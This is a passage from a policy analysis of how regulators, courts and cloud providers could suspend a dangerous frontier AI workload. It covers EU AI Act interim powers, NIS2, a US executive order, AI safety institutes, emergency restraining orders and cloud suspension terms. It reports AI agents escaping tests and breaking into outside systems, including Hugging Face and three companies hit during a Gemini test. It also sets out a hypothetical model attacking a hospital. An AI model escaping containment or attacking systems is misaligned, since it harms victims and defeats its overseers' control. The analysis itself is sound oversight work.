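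Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* says the procedural regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026. The regulation explicitly allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must find that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and that, at first sight, the developer has broken the AI Act.

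No minimum period applies, so a well-prepared Commission could perhaps give such an order within a day. The second condition could be an obstacle, though, because a developer may have done every assessment the Act requires and still have a dangerous model, in which case the Commission might find no infringement.

The emergency route is also open to legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles that let it write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that procedural rules can't create a new power to take a product off the market. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already contains the power, but then it is odd that interim measures require an infringement when Article 93 does not. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring an Article 93 measure but doesn't mention interim measures, so a developer that defied an interim order might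 be fined only for the underlying infringement.

A developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul a measure. Filing the case would not suspend the measure, but the court could. The Court of Justice can also change the amount of a fine.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so it couldn't have used them at the time. It also described informal compliance dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where these were not sufficient.

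The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU. One group of requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which is mainly a copyright matter.

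Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their summer incidents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. That report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), treats the two cases as the first test of the Act's limits. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations, and that it was planning formal proceedings against both companies, which might begin within the month or not until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

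In the months after the attack, the Commission gathered information but ordered nothing. OpenAI had already contained its agents, so this isn't a fair measure of how the Commission would handle a model that was still causing damage. It does suggest that the AI Office would enter a real emergency with little practice. The office has about 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that the office needs more technical staff, political backing and operational independence.

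Two other developments might help the AI Office learn of dangers sooner. The office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints, according to Mätzler. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' accounts, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the summer's incidents all happened during tests. In September, Google disclosed another, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say the current rules leave Europeans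 "unprotected" during testing.

The Commission disagrees. One official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the rules take effect once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, though the Commission will not apply them to testing as such. Bloomberg's sources mention another argument, that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

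The official's reading makes practical sense, since an exemption for tests has little purpose once a test is damaging other people's computers, but it is harder to find in the wording. An escaped model has not obviously been placed on the market, and the three strongest measures in Article 93 all concern the market. The second argument seems safer when the company already sells other powerful models in Europe, but it supports a fine better than an order to stop. A developer would probably stop an escaped model without an order if it could. If it couldn't, the Commission would have no one else to instruct under the Act.

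### Binding instructions to a cloud company

Another EU law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, does reach compute providers. It sets cybersecurity duties for important services, including cloud and data-centre companies. National authorities, rather than the Commission, can give large cloud and data-centre companies binding instructions, including on measures needed to prevent or remedy an incident, and can set a deadline. The authorities must normally share their preliminary findings with the company and give it time to reply first, unless that would delay an immediate response.

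This power is faster and better suited to the problem than anything in the AI Act, although its drafters were thinking of attacks on cloud companies. Like clause 43 of the British bill, it works better against a model that has broken into the cloud company's own systems than against one attacking a hospital from machines that otherwise work properly. The text doesn't require the incident to be in the company's own systems, so an official could argue that stopping the job would remedy the hospital's incident. But most of the directive concerns the security of a company's own services, and a court might well limit the power to those services too.

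The directive also excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes, so a developer's private cluster would probably not be covered. A cloud company answers mainly to the authority in the country of its main EU establishment, so a Spanish official who traced an attack to machines in Madrid might have to ask a counterpart in Ireland or Luxembourg to give the instruction. The exact powers also vary, because each country has written the directive into its own law.

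### What Executive Order 14,409 provides

The US has no equivalent of the AI Office. The nearest body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. Neither CAISI nor NIST can order a model withdrawn.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, directs several departments to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not mention CAISI, and NIST's director is only one of the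 officials consulted.

A bad result has no automatic consequences. A developer may decline to take part, or take part and then release the model anyway. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Congressman Don Beyer criticised the order for leaving companies free to release their models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

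The order also expressly preserves departments' existing legal authority, so it did not block the export-control letter to Anthropic ten days later. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, argues that the order builds significant institutions even though it is voluntary in form. Those institutions could matter later because a future shutdown law could use the NSA's classified tests as evidence. For now, a government body can declare a model dangerous, but there is no agreed consequence when it does.

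### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed under protest, as Perez recounts. News of the delay came out on June 26, and the public could use the model by July 9.

Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had similar ones by May 2026. But the government seems to have obtained much more than the agreements gave it. The Congressional Research Service describes them as a framework for receiving access to major new models before and after release, which gives the government the right to test models but not to delay them.

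OpenAI more likely agreed because it had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models after resisting a request. Reports also trace the request for OpenAI's delay to the White House and its worries about cybersecurity, and don't mention CAISI asking for the delay or finding a particular danger. The case is good evidence that the US government can slow a release without an order, but weak evidence that an institute can.

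Informal pressure to delay a model's release works quickly and doesn't disrupt other customers, because nobody depends on the model yet. It is less useful once a model is running. If the company agrees to wait, there is no order for a court to review, and the public may never learn what officials feared.

### Stopping an institute's own test

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026, agents in the institute's test runs acted on the live internet. Such problems also occur outside commercial laboratories. In October, according to Punto Informatico, EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen listed organisations whose agents had got out of control and included independent organisations that evaluate models.

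Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires letting it try dangerous things, often with its safeguards switched off. While an AI safety institute runs such a test, it is operating a frontier AI workload that may be riskier than the model's public version.

The institute's staff can end a test, and so can the department above them. Who else can do so depends on where the model runs. If the institute reaches the model through the developer's service, the developer can cut the connection. If the institute has the weights on its own or rented machines, only the compute provider could stop the test from outside. The measures in Article 93 would not apply, because they cover companies that put models on the market. A public institute would also not meet the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue condition.

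The EU's rules could make outside intervention even harder. The Commission may require a developer to turn off any logging that would record the Commission's access to the model. This keeps companies from learning how the regulator tests them, but the developer might then not notice a test going wrong. An institute could agree in advance that one person outside the test team, such as an engineer at the company hosting the machines, may end the run without asking permission. An unnecessary stop would do little damage, since restarting a test harms no customers.

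### Whether an institute should decide

An institute's main advantage is that it can estimate how likely a reported danger is to be real better than almost anyone else outside the developer. In June, senior officials spent a day acting on a report describing something that, according to Anthropic's later account, much weaker models could also do. A team that had already tested Fable 5 could have tried Amazon's technique on several models and had a first answer within hours.

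Early access to a model also helps an institute act quickly, because testing before release shows it which safeguards matter and whom to call, and lets it decide in advance which results would justify a suspension. The institute could also say when a partial measure, such as blocking one kind of request, would be enough. Officials without that knowledge tend to withdraw the whole model.

An institute knows what a model can do in general, but in an emergency it would need to know what one copy is doing now. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm, using two language models to classify them, and found no stop in about 80%. In cases involving agents where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, people mostly lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. If that is right, giving an institute the power to order a suspension would help less than making sure that someone can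 carry it out.

A more serious problem is that the American and British institutes rely on developers to show them unreleased models voluntarily. Developers would be less willing to share a model early, or to mention an awkward result, if an institute could shut down their main product. The institute might then lose the information it needs to use that power well.

The EU avoids this in principle by making access compulsory, with a fine for refusal. Perez also proposes giving supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. But AFP reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export-control order, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission had no enforcement powers early in that wait, but even with them, a fine would be ill-suited to a developer whose own government forbids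 it to share the model with foreigners.

The power to order suspensions would also change how an institute's staff spend their time. The institute would need lawyers, records that could hold up in court and someone on duty every night, and staff would have to defend its decisions when the companies they work with challenged them. The informal exchanges that make an institute useful would probably suffer, even if developers kept sending it their models.

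### Staff, budgets and political pressure

Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a company that makes one. The UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead its research. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, had led a research team at OpenAI. Such hires bring knowledge that a civil service would struggle to develop on its own, and neither appointment shows that a company influenced a decision. The worry is about small judgments, such as giving former colleagues the benefit of the doubt, and about staff who hope to return to industry at a much higher salary.

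The EU has conflict-of-interest rules for the outside experts it appoints to evaluate a model. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management or staff with a developer, and any contract between them in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and the developer can object to an appointment. An institute with power to suspend would need similar rules for its own employees, probably with a waiting period before they could join a company they had tested.

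Governments have a more direct hold over the institutes. The UK institute is part of a minister's department. CAISI sits under the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who signed the June letter to Anthropic, so a finding from CAISI would not have been independent of the person giving the order. In 2025, Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the US dropped "safety" from its own. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar, wider shift in US policy, from making models behave well to protecting them and other systems from attack. Elected governments are entitled to change priorities, but an institute that a minister can redirect like this would find it hard to resist the same minister in a dispute over a single model.

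The clearest recent sign of pressure in Washington concerns policy rather than any test result. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says that the June order was a scaled-back version of one Trump was due to sign on May 21. Trump rejected the earlier version hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser, raised concerns. Sacks's investments make industry influence a fair suspicion, but it remains unproven. He has long opposed heavy regulation on principle, and the analysis doesn't say what the administration removed or whether a developer asked for it.

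The pressure on Brussels comes largely from the US government. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations. The AI Office can evaluate a model, but the decision to restrict one belongs to the politically appointed Commission above it, which also has to consider trade and defence. These concerns make the Commission less likely to suspend an American model needlessly, but more likely to delay when a suspension is needed. Regulatory capture would cause the same delay, but here it can happen even if companies haven't asked for it.

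### Certifying the danger and leaving the order to others

An institute could certify that a danger exists while another body gives the order to suspend. The EU's system is close to this, since the panel can warn, the AI Office can evaluate and the Commission decides. But although the experts can prompt the Commission to act, they cannot stop it, because it may order a withdrawal without an alert or an evaluation.

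Making a certificate compulsory would be a much stronger protection against a political order. In June, Lutnick would have needed a technical body to confirm that Amazon's technique gave attackers something they could not get from other public models. The body might well have refused, given the evidence Anthropic later published. But the requirement would also let a slow, timid or captured institute block an urgently needed stop. The EU's scientific panel would be poorly suited to this role, since its alerts require a majority of up to 60 experts, most of whom presumably have other jobs. Its second regular meeting, on November 23, was the first in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

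Requiring the certificate after a suspension begins, rather than before, could resolve much of this. A minister or department could suspend a model at once on reasonable grounds, but a 72-hour limit, like the one that would improve Australia's power, would end the order unless the institute certified the danger. A small group of its experts, always on call, could decide by answering three narrow questions: whether the model can do what officials allege, whether other available models can do the same, and whether a smaller measure would be enough. The institute would never have to stop a company's product by itself, which might preserve some of the developers' willingness to cooperate, although they would know that its findings could keep a model offline.

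Certification works only if the certifier doesn't answer to the official who gives the order. In the US, a certificate from CAISI would add little to an order from Commerce, because CAISI is part of that department. It would add more to an order from Homeland Security, because two departments would have to agree, but the same president appoints the heads of both. A fixed term for the institute's director, a budget set for several years and a duty to publish its reasons after the emergency would make it easier for the institute to refuse.

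## Courts: emergency orders granted without hearing the other side

A judge could supply some of the independence that an AI safety institute lacks. US federal judges hold office for life, so a department that dislikes a ruling can appeal but can't replace the judge. They can also issue short-term orders ex parte, meaning without hearing the other side, and technology companies have used such orders since at least 2010 to take servers and web addresses away from criminals.

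### How a temporary restraining order works

The usual instrument is a temporary restraining order under *Rule 65* of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, which govern civil cases in federal court. A plaintiff who wants one without warning the defendant goes through five steps:

1. The plaintiff swears to specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the defendant can answer.
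2. The plaintiff's lawyer certifies in writing what efforts they made to notify the defendant, and why the court should not require notice.
3. The plaintiff gives security, usually a bond, in an amount the judge thinks would cover the defendant's costs and losses if the order proves wrongful. The US government doesn't have to give any.
4. The judge signs the order, which expires after 14 days at most. For good cause the judge can extend it by the same period again, and any longer extension needs the defendant's consent.
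5. The court holds a hearing as early as possible on a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. If the plaintiff doesn't go ahead with that request, the court must dissolve the order. The defendant can also ask the court to lift the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge agrees.

Plaintiffs usually justify the secrecy by arguing that criminals would move to other servers if warned. In a 2021 case about web addresses that imitated Microsoft's, the judge found that "good cause and the interest of justice" required an order without notice, according to JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021). The argument is weaker against a well-known AI developer with an office and a legal department. A judge would probably want someone to phone the company first, and might hear both sides by phone within an hour or two.

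The judge also considers how likely the plaintiff is to win, how likely the harm is, which side would suffer more, and the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough. A small probability of catastrophe can be reason enough for a short suspension, but a judge who follows *Winter* would have to ask whether the catastrophe is likely. The plaintiff would therefore do better to rely on damage the model is already causing than on damage it might cause later.

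A prepared plaintiff can get an order very quickly. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a public notice to the unknown operators of a malware network, lists the filings in a recent case in Miami:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| June 10 | Microsoft files a sealed complaint and asks for an emergency order |
| June 11 | The court grants the order, keeps the case sealed, and lets Microsoft demand evidence early and serve the defendants electronically |
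| June 24 | Microsoft publishes the papers |
| June 25 | The court issues a modified order, on the 14th day of the first one |
| July 7 | The court grants a preliminary injunction |

The single day between filing and order does not include preparation time. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* explains that Microsoft needs time to map the addresses and servers a criminal group uses, because an order that misses too many of them achieves little.

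### Whom the order binds

Under Rule 65(d), reproduced in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an order binds only those who have actual notice of it and are on this list: the parties; their officers, agents, employees and lawyers; and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them. A compute provider that rents machines to the defendant is not a party and usually not an agent, so the order usually binds it only if it has notice and is in active concert with its customer.

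Courts have reached different results on whether an injunction binds an internet company that was not a party to the lawsuit. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family had won an injunction against people who posted defamatory statements about them, and the website refused to take the posts down. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the site's managers were not bound, because they had only failed to act. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a New York judge held that the internet company Cloudflare was bound, because it knowingly kept providing services to a pirate music site. A compute provider that keeps a model running after reading the order looks more like Cloudflare, since it continues to supply chips and power, but a hospital under attack would not want to depend on a court accepting that argument.

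The All Writs Act of 1789 offers another way to reach a provider. It lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction, including orders to third parties. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was, and whether the FBI could have managed without the company's help. An order to a compute provider should fare well on all three factors, because the workload runs on the provider's machines, the provider routinely closes accounts, and perhaps no one else can stop the model.

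Google cited both Rule 65 and the All Writs Act when it sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) of over ten million machines. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recounts that the court first issued an emergency order on May 30. With an extension, that order lasted until June 27, or two full 14-day periods.

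The All Writs Act lets a court issue orders in support of an existing case, but it doesn't give anyone a new reason to sue. A provider can also resist an order, as Apple did in 2016 when a judge ordered it to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI dropped the request six weeks later after finding another way in, so no higher court settled how much help a court can require from a company. Suspending an account takes much less work than writing new software, so a provider would have less reason to object.

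A plaintiff can avoid all this by suing the provider, but must then accuse the provider itself of wrongdoing. In 2014 Microsoft sued the company behind No-IP, a service that gives computers a stable internet address. Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014) reports that a judge let Microsoft take over No-IP's addresses without notice, and quotes No-IP as saying that this affected millions of innocent users. According to DShield, legitimate addresses far outnumbered malicious ones, and Microsoft's systems could not handle the traffic they were supposed to pass on. No-IP said that Microsoft had never asked it to block the malicious addresses. The two companies settled within about ten days, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals who used its service.

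The No-IP case is probably the closest court precedent for a wrongful suspension of a compute provider's services. The judge had heard from nobody who could say that a phone call to No-IP might have been enough, or who had reason to question whether Microsoft's servers could handle the traffic.

### Microsoft's case over stolen access to Azure OpenAI

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud as the Azure OpenAI Service. Customers identify themselves with an API key, a 52-character string that works like a password. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the company discovered in late July 2024 that people were using stolen keys to generate prohibited images. The group had written a program, de3u, that let unskilled users request pictures from OpenAI's image generator. A relay server attached a stolen key to each request, sent the request to Microsoft,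 and saved the result on a machine at an Amazon address in Virginia. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

On December 19, 2024, Microsoft filed a sealed complaint against ten unnamed people in the federal court for eastern Virginia. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, the complaint relied on federal statutes that prohibit unauthorised access to computers, bypassing technical protections on copyrighted software, misuse of a trademark, and racketeering. The amended complaint also includes two claims under Virginia law, for interfering with Microsoft's computers and with its customers' contracts.

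The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Grande's *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security* (2025) reports that the filings became public on January 10, 2025, so the judge must have authorised the seizure within 22 days of the complaint. A repository on the code-sharing site GitHub also went offline, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*. Microsoft says that group members then began blaming one another and that some posted its lawyers' personal details online.

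On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. One reason it gave for suing them in Virginia was that they had used web addresses ending in .org and .net, and the organisations that manage those endings are based there, in Reston.

Microsoft had already stopped the misuse of the AI model about three months before it sued, by cancelling and replacing the stolen keys. Otherwise, according to the complaint, the defendants would have kept using them beyond September 2024. Microsoft needed nobody's permission to do this because it ran the service, but it needed a court order to take control of a web address that belonged to someone else. Likewise, a court order is most useful for stopping a frontier workload when the person who wants it stopped doesn't control the machines.

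### Orders to hosting companies

An October 2020 order against TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware, did require hosting companies to act. Microsoft and a financial-industry group sued in the same Virginia court on October 6 and announced the operation on October 12. The order let the plaintiffs have hosting companies disable listed internet addresses, make the servers' contents inaccessible, suspend all services to the operators, and block the operators' attempts to rent more servers.

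TrickBot's operators started adding new servers immediately. By October 18, Microsoft had counted 128 servers and disabled 120 of them. The 128 included 59 that the operators had tried to add after the operation began. Disabling the servers took constant tracking and help from partners in several countries. A model that can copy itself might move much faster than TrickBot's operators, and the list of addresses attached to a court order could be out of date before every provider had read it.

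A New York case from May 2026 shows how a court can also preserve evidence. Microsoft had sued people who fraudulently obtained its code-signing certificates, which make a program look trustworthy to Windows. internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* reports that the injunction required the registrar GoDaddy and the hosting company Cloudzy to keep a web address out of the defendants' control. The court also wanted to preserve the virtual machines that Cloudzy hosted. It noted that Microsoft had already revoked more than 200 certificates without stopping the group. An order about a frontier workload should include the same duty to preserve the machines and their records, because investigators would need them and the developer may turn out to be right.

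### A lawsuit over a runaway workload

Suppose that a model on rented machines in Virginia is deleting patient records from a hospital's network, and that its developer insists the reports are wrong. The hospital would be the most natural plaintiff, because it is suffering the injury and has the evidence. It would sue the developer and ask the court to direct the compute provider, as a third party, to suspend the account. (The model itself can't be a defendant, since it has no legal personality.)

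The hospital would struggle to find a suitable legal claim. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue over intrusions, but only when someone acted knowingly or intentionally, so a developer that never meant its model to attack a hospital has a good defence. The act also bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, which is close to what the hospital would be alleging. The claim is stronger if the developer keeps the model running after the hospital has reported the attack to it. Otherwise the hospital would have to rely on negligence or on a state-law claim for interference with its property, and no court has yet decided how these apply to an autonomous model.

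The Justice Department would have similar trouble. It can sue without giving security, and it did so in April 2017 against the operator of Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam. But in *U.S. v. Levashov* (2017), the department relied on two statutes that authorise injunctions against fraud and illegal interception, and called the operation a "fraud and wiretapping scheme". A model that deletes records may be committing neither fraud nor illegal interception. Congress could close the gap by letting the Attorney General seek an order against any AI system that is causing serious damage and that its operator can't or won't stop. The AI Kill Switch Act comes near this, but it allows lawsuits only when a company has violated the Act.

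Perez found that court orders accounted for 41 of the 241 stops in his AI incidents. Twenty-eight of those orders rested on public law, such as constitutional or administrative rules, and only 13 on private claims like the hospital's. Most of the incidents involved simpler systems than a frontier agent, but the figures suggest that private lawsuits have rarely stopped harmful systems.

The evidence would probably be the hospital's activity logs, a sworn statement from a security engineer, and something linking the attacking addresses to the developer's account. Victims may not have that link. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A plaintiff who can't identify the attacker can sue unnamed defendants and ask the judge to make providers identify the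 customer, as Microsoft did in Miami. That adds at least one more exchange before anyone can suspend the workload.

The judge must also describe in reasonable detail what the order requires, not just refer to the complaint. "Stop the model" would probably be too vague for a provider that can't see which machines run which model. An order to suspend a named account, or every machine at listed addresses, would be clear enough, though it could also stop other workloads.

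Even a good claim could fail in practice if there is no operator to serve with the papers, for instance because a model has rented machines with stolen credentials. Courts in the botnet cases partly solved this problem by allowing unnamed defendants and service by email or a public website. The order would then depend almost entirely on the provider's cooperation or on the All Writs Act.

Judges also have little technical help at this stage. A federal court can appoint its own expert, but finding one takes longer than an emergency allows, so the judge would rely on the plaintiff's engineers. Even honest engineers may misread the logs, for example by mistaking a hijacked computer for the source of an attack.

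Emergency orders are harder to use against operators and providers abroad. Microsoft needed separate orders in Britain and Florida to disrupt RedVDS, a service that rented virtual computers to fraudsters, because a British company hosted the service's machines (Computer Weekly, *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*). The British case was the first major civil action that Microsoft's cybercrime unit brought outside the United States. If copies of a model were running in five countries, the plaintiff might need lawyers in each, and some of those countries might have no comparable procedure.

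### Acting first and asking a judge afterwards

US law sometimes lets an official act before going to court. Perez contrasts two safety statutes. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor must ask a judge for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, effective for up to 60 days, when a lawsuit would be too slow. The regulator must sue to keep the order in force longer.

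Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government normally needs approval from a special court of sitting federal judges before it wiretaps a suspected foreign agent in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the wiretap immediately, but must inform a judge of that court at the time and submit an application as soon as practicable, within seven days at most. If the judge refuses or seven days pass without approval, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally can't use what it collected. Congress first allowed 24 hours for the application, then 72, and has allowed seven days since 2008.

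The court seldom refuses an application outright. By the Justice Department's count, it rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 between 1979 and 2012. More recent figures from the federal courts' administrative office also show how often judges insisted on changes. Of the 1,318 applications the court received in 2018, it granted 985 as submitted, modified 261, refused 42 in part and refused 30 (2.3%) entirely. Judges therefore changed or refused about a quarter. These public totals don't separate emergency applications from ordinary ones, so they can't show how often the Attorney General acts first and the court then refuses the application.

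A low refusal rate could mean that the judges defer too readily, or that officials prepare carefully because they know a judge will read the application. Both are probably partly true. An official who must swear to the facts within days has a reason to check them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not have that reason when he wrote to Anthropic in June.

For an AI workload, the same procedure could let a minister or department order a suspension at once while notifying a judge on duty. The official would have to file sworn evidence within 72 hours, and the order would lapse unless the judge confirmed it. The 72-hour deadline should also apply to the judge's decision, so that a slow court doesn't extend the suspension. If an institute had to certify the danger in the same period, the judge would have technical help that an ordinary emergency hearing lacks.

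The confirmation hearing could also be fairer than a FISA hearing. The target of a wiretap can't take part because the government needs to keep the wiretap secret, but a developer knows immediately that its model has gone offline. The developer could therefore attend and challenge the evidence, with lawyers who hold security clearances if some of it is classified.

FISA's penalty for a refused application would work less well for suspension orders. A court can forbid the use of a recording, but it can't undo customers' loss of a service for three days. Rule 65 doesn't require the federal government to give security, so a developer that wins would have no bond to claim against. Congress could provide compensation for orders that a judge refuses to confirm, perhaps up to a fixed limit. This would make officials more careful, but also slower to act in doubtful cases.

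### What a judge would add

A judge's main strength is independence from the people who want the order. Judge Lin's rulings on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic show that a federal court will examine officials' motives and rule against a cabinet secretary. Knowing that a judge will review an order may also discourage a minister from giving one out of spite, even if courts rarely refuse.

Even an independent judge can assess only the evidence presented. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined four FISA applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, and found at least 17 significant errors and omissions. A different judge had approved each application. Nothing suggests that the judges were biased, but no one was there to tell them what the FBI had left out. This is the strongest reason to hear from the developer as early as possible.

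Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. In *Winter*, a case about Navy training with sonar that might injure whales, the Supreme Court gave great weight to senior officers' views on what the training required. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the military when it left Anthropic's designation in force. If the head of an intelligence agency told a judge that a model could disable power stations, the judge would be very unlikely to refuse a three-day suspension. After three days, with the developer's engineers and an institute's findings in court, the judge would have a much better basis for refusing to continue it.

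A court's refusal also has to prevent officials from issuing the same order again. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a judge blocked the measure for being too broad. According to Perez, the department then withdrew it and issued a second one with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the judge had blocked only the first measure, not the department's power to impose another. A statute for AI workloads would need to bar officials from repeating a refused order without new evidence. Otherwise, a determined minister could keep a model offline by signing a new order every 72 hours.

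## The compute provider's own judgment

A compute provider can suspend a workload without an order from a minister or a judge. It controls the machines, and its contract with the developer usually lets it suspend the account. Cloud companies suspend customers every day for sending spam or not paying their bills. They rarely suspend large customers, and there is no publicly known case of a cloud company suspending a frontier developer because a model was misbehaving.

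### What the contracts allow

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold two-thirds of the cloud market, according to Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), so their standard terms set the rules for most customers.

AWS (2026) may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services "or any third party". This clearly covers a model attacking a hospital from rented Amazon machines. An ordinary commercial contract therefore gives a clearer power to stop such a model than clause 43 of the British bill or the EU's NIS2 directive. AWS can also suspend a customer for suspected fraud, a serious breach of the contract, or use that could harm other customers' systems or expose someone to liability.

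Microsoft's product terms forbid customers to try to break into or disrupt any service, device or network, a ban that would also cover the hospital. The company promises to suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary, and to give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately. Under the older subscription agreement that Microsoft still posts online, a suspension also lasts only as long as the reason for it.

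Google (2025) normally gives a customer who breaks its acceptable use policy 24 hours to correct the violation. It can suspend at once to protect its own services, its infrastructure or its other customers, which wouldn't cover an outside hospital. But it can also suspend at once for breach of a separate list of restrictions, which includes a ban on violating the acceptable use policy. Google could therefore probably skip the 24 hours whenever it wanted, although a customer could argue that this makes the 24-hour rule pointless. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, detected a revision in September 2026 that widened Google's grounds for suspension over the risk of non-payment.

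| | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before an emergency suspension | None required | None required | None required |
| Limit on how much it suspends | None stated | The minimum necessary | None stated |
| If the problem continues | May end the contract after 30 days | May end the subscription and delete the data after 60 days | Marks the project for deletion after nine months |
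| Usual limit on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |

A suspended customer has weak remedies. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for the service being unavailable, and it can charge fees for the suspension period. Google must explain the basis for a suspension if the customer asks, unless the law forbids it, and must restore the service once the problem is resolved. Google hears appeals against its own suspensions, and promises on a help page that staff will answer most of them within two business days.

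Deletion periods also matter because a suspension should be reversible. Google's *Project suspension guidelines* explain that a suspension shuts down all of a project's running workloads, and that full deletion follows about 30 days after Google marks the project. In a dispute over a frontier model, the provider could delete the model's weights and activity records while investigators still needed them. Nothing in these terms requires the provider to keep them for an investigation.

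These terms are for customers who sign up online. Google's do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate version of the contract, as a developer spending billions of dollars on computing almost certainly has. Such contracts are private and might require longer notice, a call to a named executive or much larger damages for a mistaken suspension, so the published terms show only what a provider asks for when the customer has no bargaining power.

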